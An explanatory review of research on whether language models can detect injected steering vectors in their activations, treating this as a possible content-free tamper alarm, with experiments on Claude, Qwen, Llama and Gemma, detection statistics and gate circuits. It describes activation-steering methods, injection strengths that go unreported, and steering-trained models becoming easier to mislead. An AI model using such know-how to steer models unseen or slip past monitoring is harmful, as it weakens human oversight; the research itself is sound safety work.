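# Can a language model's vague sense that something is wrong serve as an internal alarm?

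## What would it mean for a model to sense that something is wrong?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from everything before it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether such a model can report on that computation. They deliberately disturb the computation and ask the model whether anything has happened. Models often miss the disturbance, and when they report one, they frequently misidentify it. This leaves a content-free signal, which indicates that something is unusual but carries little or no information about what it is. People who run AI systems might be able to use that signal as an alarm for tampering, unfamiliar inputs or hidden manipulation.

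Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. A message tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's turn reads "Ok." The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lederman and Mahowald's grading instructions include an example of a wrong answer, in which the injected concept is "algorithms" and the model replies, "I detect an injected thought about apple." The example is representative, since "apple" was the most common wrong answer from both models. The model in the example is right that the researcher injected a thought but wrong about what the thought was.

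"Sense" and "notice" are shorthand here for what a model computes and writes. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the computation behind models' reports of noticing something in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and they say their results are not evidence of subjective experience.

### Activations and how to disturb them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which do arithmetic on them. The numbers each layer produces are called activations. Activations vary with the text, while the model's weights, the numbers inside each layer that were set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

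Each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives, and this running total is called the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that much of this research uses, has 62 layers, and its residual stream holds 5,376 numbers at each token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token.

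A list of 5,376 numbers is also a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. A steering vector is such a direction, in a form that someone can add to the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a simple recipe. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. Whatever all the prompts have in common cancels out, and the remainder stands for bread. The experimenter then adds that remainder while the model is working on a different text:

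h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector for that layer, α sets the strength, and h′ is what the later layers receive in place of h. The text and the weights don't change. Concept injection means adding a steering vector in this way and asking the model whether it notices.

If α is too small, the injection may have no noticeable effect, while a very large α makes the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Values of α can't be compared directly across studies, because the vectors are scaled differently. Macar and colleagues multiply the raw vector by 4. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, inject at the same layer of the same model with α = 0.2, because they first rescale the vector to the length of h.

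Researchers can also read the residual stream without changing it. Since every layer adds to the same total, one can stop at layer ℓ and ask what the model would say if the remaining layers added nothing. This is the logit lens:

logits at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

W is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to score the vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the rescaling just before it. The scores give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer, which show how the model's leaning develops on the way to an answer. This picture is approximate because the middle layers may not store information in a form that W can decode, and Theia Vogel warns in the blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025) that the lens can mislead.

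### Detection and identification

Detection means reporting that something unusual has happened, whatever it was, while identification means naming it correctly. A model can do either without the other, so identification is not just a more complete form of detection.

A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has to name a word may well name the right one without having detected any interference. Macar and colleagues measure this effect with a prefill, which is text that someone else puts in the model's turn as if the model had written it. (The "Ok." in Lederman and Mahowald's conversation is another prefill.) Their prefill reads "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", and the model has to finish the sentence. A correct word shows that the concept has reached the output, but doesn't show whether the model would have reported anything on its own.

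Detection lacks this shortcut, because a vector for bread has no evident link to the idea of having been injected. Macar and colleagues argue that, to answer "yes" on the right trials and "no" on the others, the model must register whether its internal state fits the conversation. It can register a mismatch without identifying it. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images as well as text, reported the presence of 61% of the concepts that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected but named only 3.3% of them. Lindsey injected random directions, which stand for no known concept. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely detected these, and when it did, it still named concepts, including "Pennsylvania".

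People experience a similar state called the feeling of knowing, the sense that they know an answer they can't currently recall. Psychologists have theories about when this feeling is right, and their predictions could be tested on models.

### Where a signal can show

A disturbance can appear in a model's activations, behaviour or explicit reports, and it often appears in only one of them.

Vogel injected "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked the model about it. The model replied that there had been no injected thought, but the probability of "yes" at that point had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%, far too small a change to show up in ordinary replies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the same model and found a strong leaning towards "yes" a few layers before the end, which the last two or three layers then weakened. An engineer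 with access to the activations could have detected this signal, but someone reading the reply would have missed it.

Behaviour can also reveal a disturbance. After an injection of "ocean", one of Lindsey's models wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked for plain captions of photographs, without mentioning injected thoughts, and the objects they had injected appeared in up to 87% of the captions. But a model that drifts into talk of the sea is only showing the effect of the disturbance, and an observer has to treat that as a warning. This differs from behaviour that responds to the disturbance, such as disowning a sentence or breaking off a task.

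An explicit report is the easiest of the three to use, since anyone can read it in the reply. But it also depends on how the model has learned to talk about itself. During post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, models pick up a habit of denying that they have inner states, and Vogel suspects that this habit hides accurate signals. So a model that answers "no" may still have a signal in its activations. Sometimes the rest of the reply shows little sign of it either. When Macar and colleagues injected "Silk" into Gemma 3 27B, the model said it detected nothing and wrote nothing that suggested silk.

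### What an alarm might warn of

Concept injection is convenient for research because the experimenter knows exactly what happened and when. A working alarm would face a wider range of troubles:

- Altered activations. Someone with access to the running model adds or removes directions, as in the equation above.
- Edited text. Someone rewrites the model's earlier replies or prefills its next one, so that it continues from words it never chose.
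- Altered weights. Further training, or direct editing, changes the model itself. Vogel tried a temporary version of this, swapping in a copy of the model with different training to process the first part of a conversation.
- Unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has interfered, but the text is unlike anything in training and the model's answers may be unreliable.
- Manipulation through the prompt. The text contains a trick, such as a disguised harmful request or a hidden instruction inside a web page.

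There is no strong reason to expect one signal to cover all five. An injected vector arrives in the middle of a computation and clashes with the surrounding text. Altered weights shape the whole computation from the start, including whatever part would raise the alarm. A manipulative prompt can be ordinary text that the model processes in the ordinary way.

### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to say "yes"

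Any alarm has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Here, the hit rate is the share of disturbed trials on which the model reports a disturbance, and the false-alarm rate is the share of undisturbed trials on which it reports one. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate of 100%.

Suppose that every trial leaves the model with some amount of internal evidence that something is off. The amount varies from trial to trial, even when nothing has happened, and is higher on average after a disturbance. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, its response threshold. Sensitivity is a separate property: how far apart the disturbed and undisturbed trials lie on the scale of evidence. If both kinds of trial follow bell curves of equal width, the usual measure of sensitivity is

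d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the model cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. The figures below are invented, with 100 disturbed and 100 undisturbed trials for each row.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 31 | 7 | 24 | 1.0 |
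| A, with a lower threshold | 69 | 31 | 38 | 1.0 |
| B, more sensitive | 69 | 7 | 62 | 2.0 |
| C, guessing | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering Model A's threshold more than doubles its hits and raises its false alarms more than fourfold. The model is no better at detecting changes in its own state, because it only outputs "yes" on weaker evidence. Hits minus false alarms, a common summary in this research, still rises from 24 to 38, while d′ stays the same. Model B catches as many disturbances as Model A does at the lower threshold, with fewer than a quarter of the false alarms, so only Model B has improved as a detector.

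Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B closely resembled Model C. Macar and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 42.3% and a hit rate no higher than that. The post-trained version had a hit rate of about 38% and no false alarms, so hit rate alone would barely distinguish the two.

The wording of a prompt can also shift the threshold. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues rephrased theirs, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought for 93% of the object pictures, although they had injected nothing. It gave associations with the pictures, such as "temptation" for an apple.

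A low false-alarm rate cannot rule out that the injection itself biases the model towards "yes", whatever the question. This bias would raise hits but not false alarms, because undisturbed trials contain no injection, and the result would look just like model B. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this pattern in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Injections raised the score for "yes" about as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater as when it was about the injection. Experiments therefore need to include control questions whose answer is plainly "no", asked under the same injection.

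### What a warning without content is good for

An operator can act on a warning before knowing its cause. The system could pause, save its activations for inspection, run the same request on a clean copy of the weights, or pass the case to a person. These responses take time or resources, but none requires the model to name the problem. A wrong name, such as "apple" in place of "algorithms", does harm only if the operator believes it and looks for the wrong problem.

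The main attraction of a detector that doesn't need to identify what is wrong is that it might also catch disturbances nobody thought to list in advance. Hahami and colleagues describe the larger hope that models could monitor themselves and flag trouble before it reaches the output. They also warn that if the reports are unreliable, a safety plan that relies on them gives false assurance. When a weak detector reports nothing, that is poor evidence that all is well, especially if someone may have tampered with both the model and its reports.

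The alarm also does not distinguish an attack from a harmless oddity, or repair anything. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect steering, then steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five models in that comparison gave the wrong answer more often than before the training; for Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. A model can therefore become good at reporting steering while also becoming easier to steer. Macar and colleagues recommend treating such reports as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings, so other tools would still have to diagnose the problem and fix it.

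## Can a model tell that its activations were changed without knowing how?

Most of the evidence for a warning without content comes from concept injection. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced this method in October 2025 to test whether language models can describe their own internal states accurately. Lindsey gave a reply credit only if the model both reported an injection and named the right concept. The replies that suggest a warning without content got no credit, because the model reported an injection but named the wrong concept.

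### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey chose 50 words at random and made a steering vector for each with the "Tell me about bread" recipe. The test used the conversation that Lederman and Mahowald later copied, which tells the model that a thought will be injected on half of the trials. The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues while the model writes its answer, so the vector affects the processing of the question and the reply but not the earlier explanation. Lindsey ran the test on nine released Claude models, at many layers and several strengths, and added control trials with the same text and no injection.

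Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A trial counted as a success if the model coherently reported noticing an injected thought, did so before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts about two-thirds of the way through its layers at a strength of 2. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, but a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result.

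The 20% excludes replies that reported an injection but misnamed the concept, so it is not a hit rate. It is also a best case, since Lindsey searched for the layer and injection strength that gave the highest figure. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) followed Lindsey's procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which also detected and named 20% of the concepts.

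Most trials failed, in ways that depended on the injection strength. After weak injections, the model usually denied noticing anything, and it missed some concepts even at strengths where it detected others. Strong injections overwhelmed the model. With "dust", it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" as though it could see one, and with "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Successes were most common at strengths of 2 and 4, but someone who tampers with a model has no reason to keep to those strengths. A weaker injection may go unreported, although a much stronger one will be obvious to anyone who reads the output.

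Lindsey also tried leaving out the explanation and asking only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" This is closer to how an alarm would have to work, since ordinary conversations don't begin with an explanation of concept injection. Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, a d′ of only about 0.6. In just two of the 50 trials with an injection, the reply suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

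### Why the report has to come early

A model that has written three sentences about the sea could infer from its own text that something is wrong, but so could any other reader, so the model's report would add little. For this reason, Lindsey requires the internal state to influence the report directly, not through words the model has already written. One reply to an injection of "amphitheaters" fails this requirement. The model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state "feels like my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. In the successful trials, the model said it detected an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

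An early "yes" may not mean that the model detected anything. A "bread" vector might push the model towards any reply that lets it talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do that. Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 could then mention the concept without claiming to detect it, but it still detected and named the concept in 18% of 50 trials, so the push towards the word doesn't account for the claim.

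The early part of a reply is also the only part an experimenter can check. After Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting and described it as "overly intense". The experimenter knows that a vector was injected and what it represented, but cannot confirm the intensity. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged.

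Opus 4 and 4.1 were released in 2025. Injection requires access to a model's activations, so researchers outside the companies use models whose weights anyone can download. The later experiments described here all used such models, so they don't show how the closed frontier models released in 2026 would perform. Lindsey's results are a poor basis for a guess, because although the two most capable models did best, capability and success were only loosely related among the others.

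### Counting detection and naming separately

Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and identification separately. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 words and injected all 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials. Llama 3.1 405B needed stronger injections, and their main results for it come from 26,272 trials at eight layers and four strengths.

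Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected from 3.6% of injections at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. Llama detected from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. Correct naming peaked at 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama, so at Qwen's best layer for detection, roughly three-quarters or more of its reports gave a wrong name or no name. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so either could still have a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

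These percentages leave out replies that the grader classed as garbled, off topic or hallucinated. That makes sense in a study of introspection, because a garbled reply doesn't show what the model noticed, but it means the rates can overstate how often the model would raise an alarm. Suppose only 40% of replies to some injection are coherent and half of those report it. The published hit rate would be 50%, but the model would have raised the alarm on only 20% of the trials with an injection. The problem is worst with strong injections and at certain layers. Qwen's coherence dropped sharply at layers 65 to 75, including layer 70, where its naming was best.

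### What the wrong guesses look like

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came next with 6.0%. Llama's guesses were more varied, but "apple" still led with 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would likely be near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". The frequency of "apple" across hundreds of different injections suggests that the models give a default answer when they have to name a concept.

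The source of this default is less clear. "Apple" makes up only 0.003% of the words in a large collection of subtitles. When Lederman and Mahowald asked an undisturbed Qwen to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but this fell to 2.1% when they asked for the first word that came to mind. Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% in response to "Name a word", and its preference for the word under injection remains unexplained. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lindsey saw something similar in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. In its false alarms, the words it most often claimed to detect were "apple" and "elephant".

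The grading weakens part of this argument. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader to be very lenient and to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning". Near misses therefore counted as correct, so the guesses marked wrong were almost by definition unrelated to the injected concept. The results are still informative because near misses must have been rare, since correct and nearly correct names together never exceeded 13.9%.

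### Moving one ability without the other

If detection and identification use different processes, an experimenter should be able to change one and leave the other mostly unchanged. Lederman and Mahowald tried this in three ways.

Lederman and Mahowald first gave the model a hint by replacing "Ok." in its turn with the name of the concept, so that before an injection of "bread" the model appeared to have said "Bread." The word alone produced no false alarms. With the injection, it raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35) and how often it detected the injection by up to 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75). Llama's largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points, respectively. In both models, the hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects the disturbance internally and works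 out the concept by other means, such as reading the hint. But a hint would also help a model that had a faint trace of the concept, just as people can recognise a name they couldn't recall. The result shows that different things help the two abilities, but it doesn't show that the signal carries no information about the concept.

When the injection stopped at the end of the question, so that the model wrote its reply undisturbed, Qwen's hit rate barely changed, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often. This fits the idea that Qwen gets the word right because the injection keeps steering its reply, rather than because of anything it detected earlier. However, the drop in mentions was clear only for injections at layer 50 and above. Stopping early made no significant difference to mentions at layers 20 to 40. These include the layers where Qwen detected injections best, so the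 evidence that detecting an injection is separate from naming it is weaker there.

Lederman and Mahowald also measured when each kind of answer appeared, using injections at layers 20 to 35. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came later, at about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. They suggest that Qwen says "apple" unless the steering has had time to push it towards the right word. A grader that read the replies word by word also found that the claim of detection came before any name, often in the first token. This order is only weak evidence that detection happens before identification, because the question asks about detection first. The delay between wrong and right names is harder to explain if the model had already identified the concept when it said "yes".

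### A true report with an invented explanation

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people could describe what they had decided, but their explanations often missed the factors that had influenced them. In a later example, a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the researchers then handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice the switch, and some gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

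Such an explanation is usually called a confabulation, an answer that someone makes up without intending to deceive. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, a model detects a real anomaly in its processing and then confabulates what it was. The parallel with people is useful because both halves of the model's reply have the same confident tone, so a reader can't tell from the wording that "yes" deserves more trust than "apple". But the parallel is inexact, because the people in Nisbett and Wilson's review were mostly wrong about causes, whereas the models are wrong about what is present. It also holds only if the "yes" is a real detection.

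### Answers to questions that deserve a "no"

To check this, Lederman and Mahowald asked other questions under the same kind of injection, starting with 20 ordinary ones, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The injections rarely turned a "no" into a "yes". The main exception was that Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time.

Qwen made more false claims when the questions resembled the original prompt. The researchers told it that they could give it the sensation of having hands, and would do so on half of the trials. With concept injections at layer 30 and a strength of 6, it said it could feel its hands 29% of the time. In the same setting, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never did without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald report corresponding rates of 30–60% for injected thoughts, and the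 rates of false claims stayed lower at these layers. Some effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than the raw hit rates suggest. If injections make a model agree to strange claims of any kind, 29% is a rough estimate of how often it would have answered "yes" anyway.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript of the test with another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. At early layers it said "yes" much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this gap as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own states. But the transcript had also made the prompt much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it said "yes" less often there too, so they withdrew the interpretation.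 A shorter prompt about another model brought back part of the gap. They still consider the detection real at the best layers, but say it is highly sensitive to prompts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models detect injections, but question whether this is more than sensitivity to any irregularity. Whether the model can identify the injected concept is a separate question.

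### A signal that fades before the reply

Hit rates may also understate what the model computes. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials on which the model coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection. The late layers then lowered it again. Injections mostly lowered the ratio on ordinary control questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

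Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw the same fading in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the signal was also slow to appear. They injected at layers 21 to 42 of 64, but the lens showed no difference until about layer 48. Under some prompts, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62. The signal also weakened in the final layers of two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations. Post-training may have taught models not to claim unusual abilities. AI systems may report on their internals so rarely in ordinary text that the model treats such a report as unlikely. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. They tested none of these directly, but experiments on Gemma 3 27B favour the first, because detection in that model appears only after post-training and rises when researchers remove a refusal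 direction.

### When the injection is already over

In the experiments so far, the vector was usually still active while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead injected a concept vector while the model read the researcher's first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking any questions. Traces of the injection remained in the key-value cache, which stores information about each token the model reads for use in processing later tokens. The researchers then asked about an injected thought, started the model's answer with "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so it had no strange text of its own to infer the injection from.

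When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. These figures are averages over nine concepts and give the probability of "yes" as the next word, not the share of written replies. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

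The document didn't reliably help, and it made Llama 3.3 70B worse, with a false-alarm rate of 97%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a vaguer question worked better than an accurate one. When asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model was 84% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, with meaningless filler text in place of the document. That question is also easier because a concept can be salient without the model detecting that anyone put it there.

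In some trials, the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations but falsely told it that they had retrained its weights. The model performed about as well as it did when they described the change correctly. It seems to detect that something changed, but not what kind of change it was.

### Does the concept survive as well?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested identification. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked it for a number. A simple push towards the word "love" wouldn't produce the right digit. They measured success as mutual information, the amount by which the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

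MI = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

Here i is the injected concept, j is the concept the model chose, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the choices are unrelated to the injections, MI is zero. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect answers would give 3.17 bits. The model got 0.61 bits with the plain question and 1.05 bits with the informative document. This is equivalent to narrowing nine possibilities to about six with the plain question, and to a little over four with the document. These figures come from layer 62, before the final layers weaken the signal, so the model's written answers would contain less information.

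Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model picked "programming" for 99.7% of the programming injections and "truth" for 95.6% of the truth injections, but "cats" for only 0.4% and "bread" for 0.2%. It also favoured "programming" and "truth" when the researchers had injected something else, and the two words made up three-quarters of all its choices. Similarly, "apple" made up three-quarters of the larger Qwen's wrong guesses. The result for "love" is better evidence that the model had real information about the injected concept, because it chose "love" for 38.9% of love injections, eight times the average rate at which it chose that word.

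Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as proof that the signal is more than generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them. For example, if a trace of "love" remains in the cache, the word may stand out when the model later reads it in a list, and the model can pick its number without registering that someone injected the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues now accept this limit on their evidence. Their own results give another reason for caution, because the mutual information was highest, at 1.66 bits, under a prompt with which the model couldn't tell injected from undisturbed trials at all. Information about the concept was present even though the model didn't detect the injection, which is the reverse of what Lederman and Mahowald found.

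An experiment on untrained networks supports the reply. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) fed nine numbered sentences to networks with random weights and added a strong random vector to one of the sentences. They then trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at a later token. The classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% by chance. An untrained network recognises nothing, so a classifier's success in detecting a disturbance doesn't prove that the network recognised it. The experiment tested for the position of the disturbance rather than its meaning, but the same caution applies to both.

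### How far is the signal free of content?

Good evidence supports the weaker claim that models often detect a disturbance without being able to name it. The rates below come from different prompts, disturbance strengths and grading rules, so only rates in the same row can be compared. Lindsey's score requires the model to both detect the disturbance and name it correctly.

| Study | Model | Reports an injection | Names it correctly | False alarms |
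|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | no separate figure | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 |

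Studies of models' internals also suggest that detecting a change is partly separate from identifying or locating it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues found that models identify a change using later layers that overlap only weakly with those they use to detect it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of ten positions in a text, or none, and asked models from three families which position it was, if any. One small set of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and another influenced which position it named.

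Lederman and Mahowald make the stronger claim that models name the right concept only because steering pushes the word into their output. The best evidence against this comes from Gemma 3 27B, which Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the same injections with two different requests. It named 31.3% of the concepts when asked about injected thoughts, but only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If steering alone were responsible, it should have pushed the word out in both cases. But the comparison isn't decisive, because small changes in wording can greatly affect which word a model produces, as Qwen's shift from 97% to 2.1% for "apple" shows. Gemma was also the exception in that study. All three Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, naming fewer concepts when asked about injected thoughts.

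A model's ability to detect a change can also depend on what was injected, even when the model can say little about it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma, which detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the rest less often. Models detect random directions even less often. Lindsey had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and Opus 4.1 still reported only 9 out of 100. Gemma reported none of the 150 that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried. However, models can detect some changes that contain no concept. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) studied random noise and dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They found that the ability to say where these had been applied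 emerges during pretraining.

"Content-free" is therefore accurate for many individual reports but too strong for the signal in general. Some models sometimes have some information about the concept, but no experiment has yet shown whether they recognise it as the injected one. An operator can use the names the models give without settling this. Discarding every "apple" from Qwen3-235B would remove three-quarters of its wrong guesses while losing almost no correct ones, since "apple" wasn't among the 821 concepts. The same rule would remove only about a fifth of Llama's wrong guesses.

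## What computation produces the signal, and can training strengthen it?

A model that reports disturbances it can't name must contain something that responds similarly to many different disturbances. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, at a strength of 4, and ran 100 trials for each. The model reported an injection on 38.2% of trials, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts, including garlic and trees, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, including irony, pillows and silk.

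Each layer of the model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each token separately. To find out which parts matter, the researchers ran trials with an injection but replaced one part's output with its average from trials without an injection. Replacing a whole attention layer's output had little effect on the hit rate. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 cut the hit rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop from any single part. They also did the reverse, copying outputs from trials with an injection into trials without one. Only copying the output of the MLP at layer 45 made the model significantly more likely to report an injection that hadn't happened.

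### Evidence carriers and gates

An MLP's raw numbers are hard to interpret, so Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of an MLP. A transcoder splits the MLP's computation into features, about 262,000 per layer here. Each feature responds to a particular pattern in the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed direction back to it. Researchers can often guess what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it most.

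Some features, which Macar and colleagues call gates, push the answer towards "No". The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "a resounding NO". In the injection test it is most active when nothing has been injected, so "No" is the model's default answer.

The features called evidence carriers mostly come earlier than the gates and are most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger along that feature's preferred direction. Some are specific to a topic. A feature for astronomical phenomena responds to "constellations", and one for geological terms responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and are active in ordinary text around interjections and informal changes of subject. The carriers make the gates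 less active by adding directions to the residual stream. When the gates are suppressed enough, they no longer support the answer "No", and the model can report an injection.

This arrangement would explain how a report can have almost no content. The carriers for "granite" and "constellations" differ, but they act on the same gates, and a gate's activity reflects how much suppression it receives, whatever the source. The concept is still present elsewhere in the model, where later layers that handle naming can use it.

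### Switching the gates back on

Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features directly. To move a feature from its current activity F to a target T, they added

Δ = (T − F) · d

to the MLP's output, where d is the direction that the feature writes. They call it ablation when the target is the feature's activity on an undisturbed trial. For a gate, this restores the default "No", since gates are most active when nothing has happened.

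Ablating the top 200 gates on injected trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, a drop of about three-quarters. In the reverse test, the researchers gave undisturbed trials the suppressed gate activity from injected ones, and the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time, less than two-thirds the rate for real injections. The gates are a large part of the mechanism, but something else contributes.

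Neither test had a measurable effect on detection when repeated on the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes". In this model, an injection therefore seems to lead to detection mainly by weakening "No", rather than through the features that most directly promote "Yes".

The carriers are harder to test because there are so many. Ablating 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and copying their activity into undisturbed trials raised reports to only about 10.5%. No small group of carriers was essential. Ablating all the carriers linked to the top gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, as the proposed circuit predicts.

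In the same tests, Macar and colleagues forced the model to name the concept, and it was right 57.7% of the time. Ablating the gates lowered this to 46.2%, and ablating the carriers to 38.3%. The carriers seem to hold more of the information needed for naming than the gates do, even though they affect detection only in large numbers.

Missed injections also fit this explanation, but less well. The top gate stayed more active for concepts that the model rarely detected, such as "monuments", which suggests that those injections suppressed it too little. But the correlation between the gate's activity and the detection rate was only −0.23, so this gate alone poorly predicts whether the model will detect a given concept.

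### Why one direction is not enough

Macar and colleagues varied the injection strength from negative values, which subtract the concept vector, to positive values, which add it. The top gate was most active at zero and became less active as the injection grew stronger in either direction.

A single feature can't produce this shape alone. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and becomes active if the sum is high enough. If adding a vector lowers the sum, subtracting the vector must raise it. Features in an earlier layer can solve the problem. In a stripped-down version with two carriers, one responds when the vector is added and the other when it is subtracted:

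c₁ = max(0, αs)  and  c₂ = max(0, −αs)

gate = max(0, g₀ − w(c₁ + c₂)) = max(0, g₀ − w|αs|)

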